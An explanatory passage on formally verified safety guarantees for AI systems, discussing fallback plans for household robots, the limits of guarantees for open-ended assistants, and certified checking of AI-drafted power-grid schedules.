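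No fence separates a household robot from people, and stopping may not be safe. If the robot freezes while helping somebody out of a chair, the person may fall. The backup needs its own plan, such as lowering the person slowly back into the chair, and somebody has to show that this plan is safe for people of different weights and strengths. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a system to combine a strong model of the machine with a weaker one of the people around it. Developers can start with limits on speed and force, which apply whether or not the robot recognises a person. But limits low enough to prevent injury may also leave the robot too weak to lift anyone. For stronger movements, the safety claim will depend on how reliably the robot detects people, and developers can support an estimate of that reliability only with statistics from homes like those where the robot will work.

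Neither design currently offers a general guarantee for an open-ended assistant. Whether advice harms someone depends on facts about that person and the world that no available model covers, and learning the consequences of advice as latent states would not make them easier to check. A developer can still verify narrow permissions, for example that the assistant never transfers money without the owner's confirmation.

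Some tasks can also be moved from conversation to a domain with a good model. For example, an assistant might draft a schedule for a power grid, and a verifier would check the schedule against a formal model of the grid before an operator sees it. The 2026 thesis calls this certified decision support. The certificate would cover the schedule but not the assistant's explanation of why the operator should choose it.
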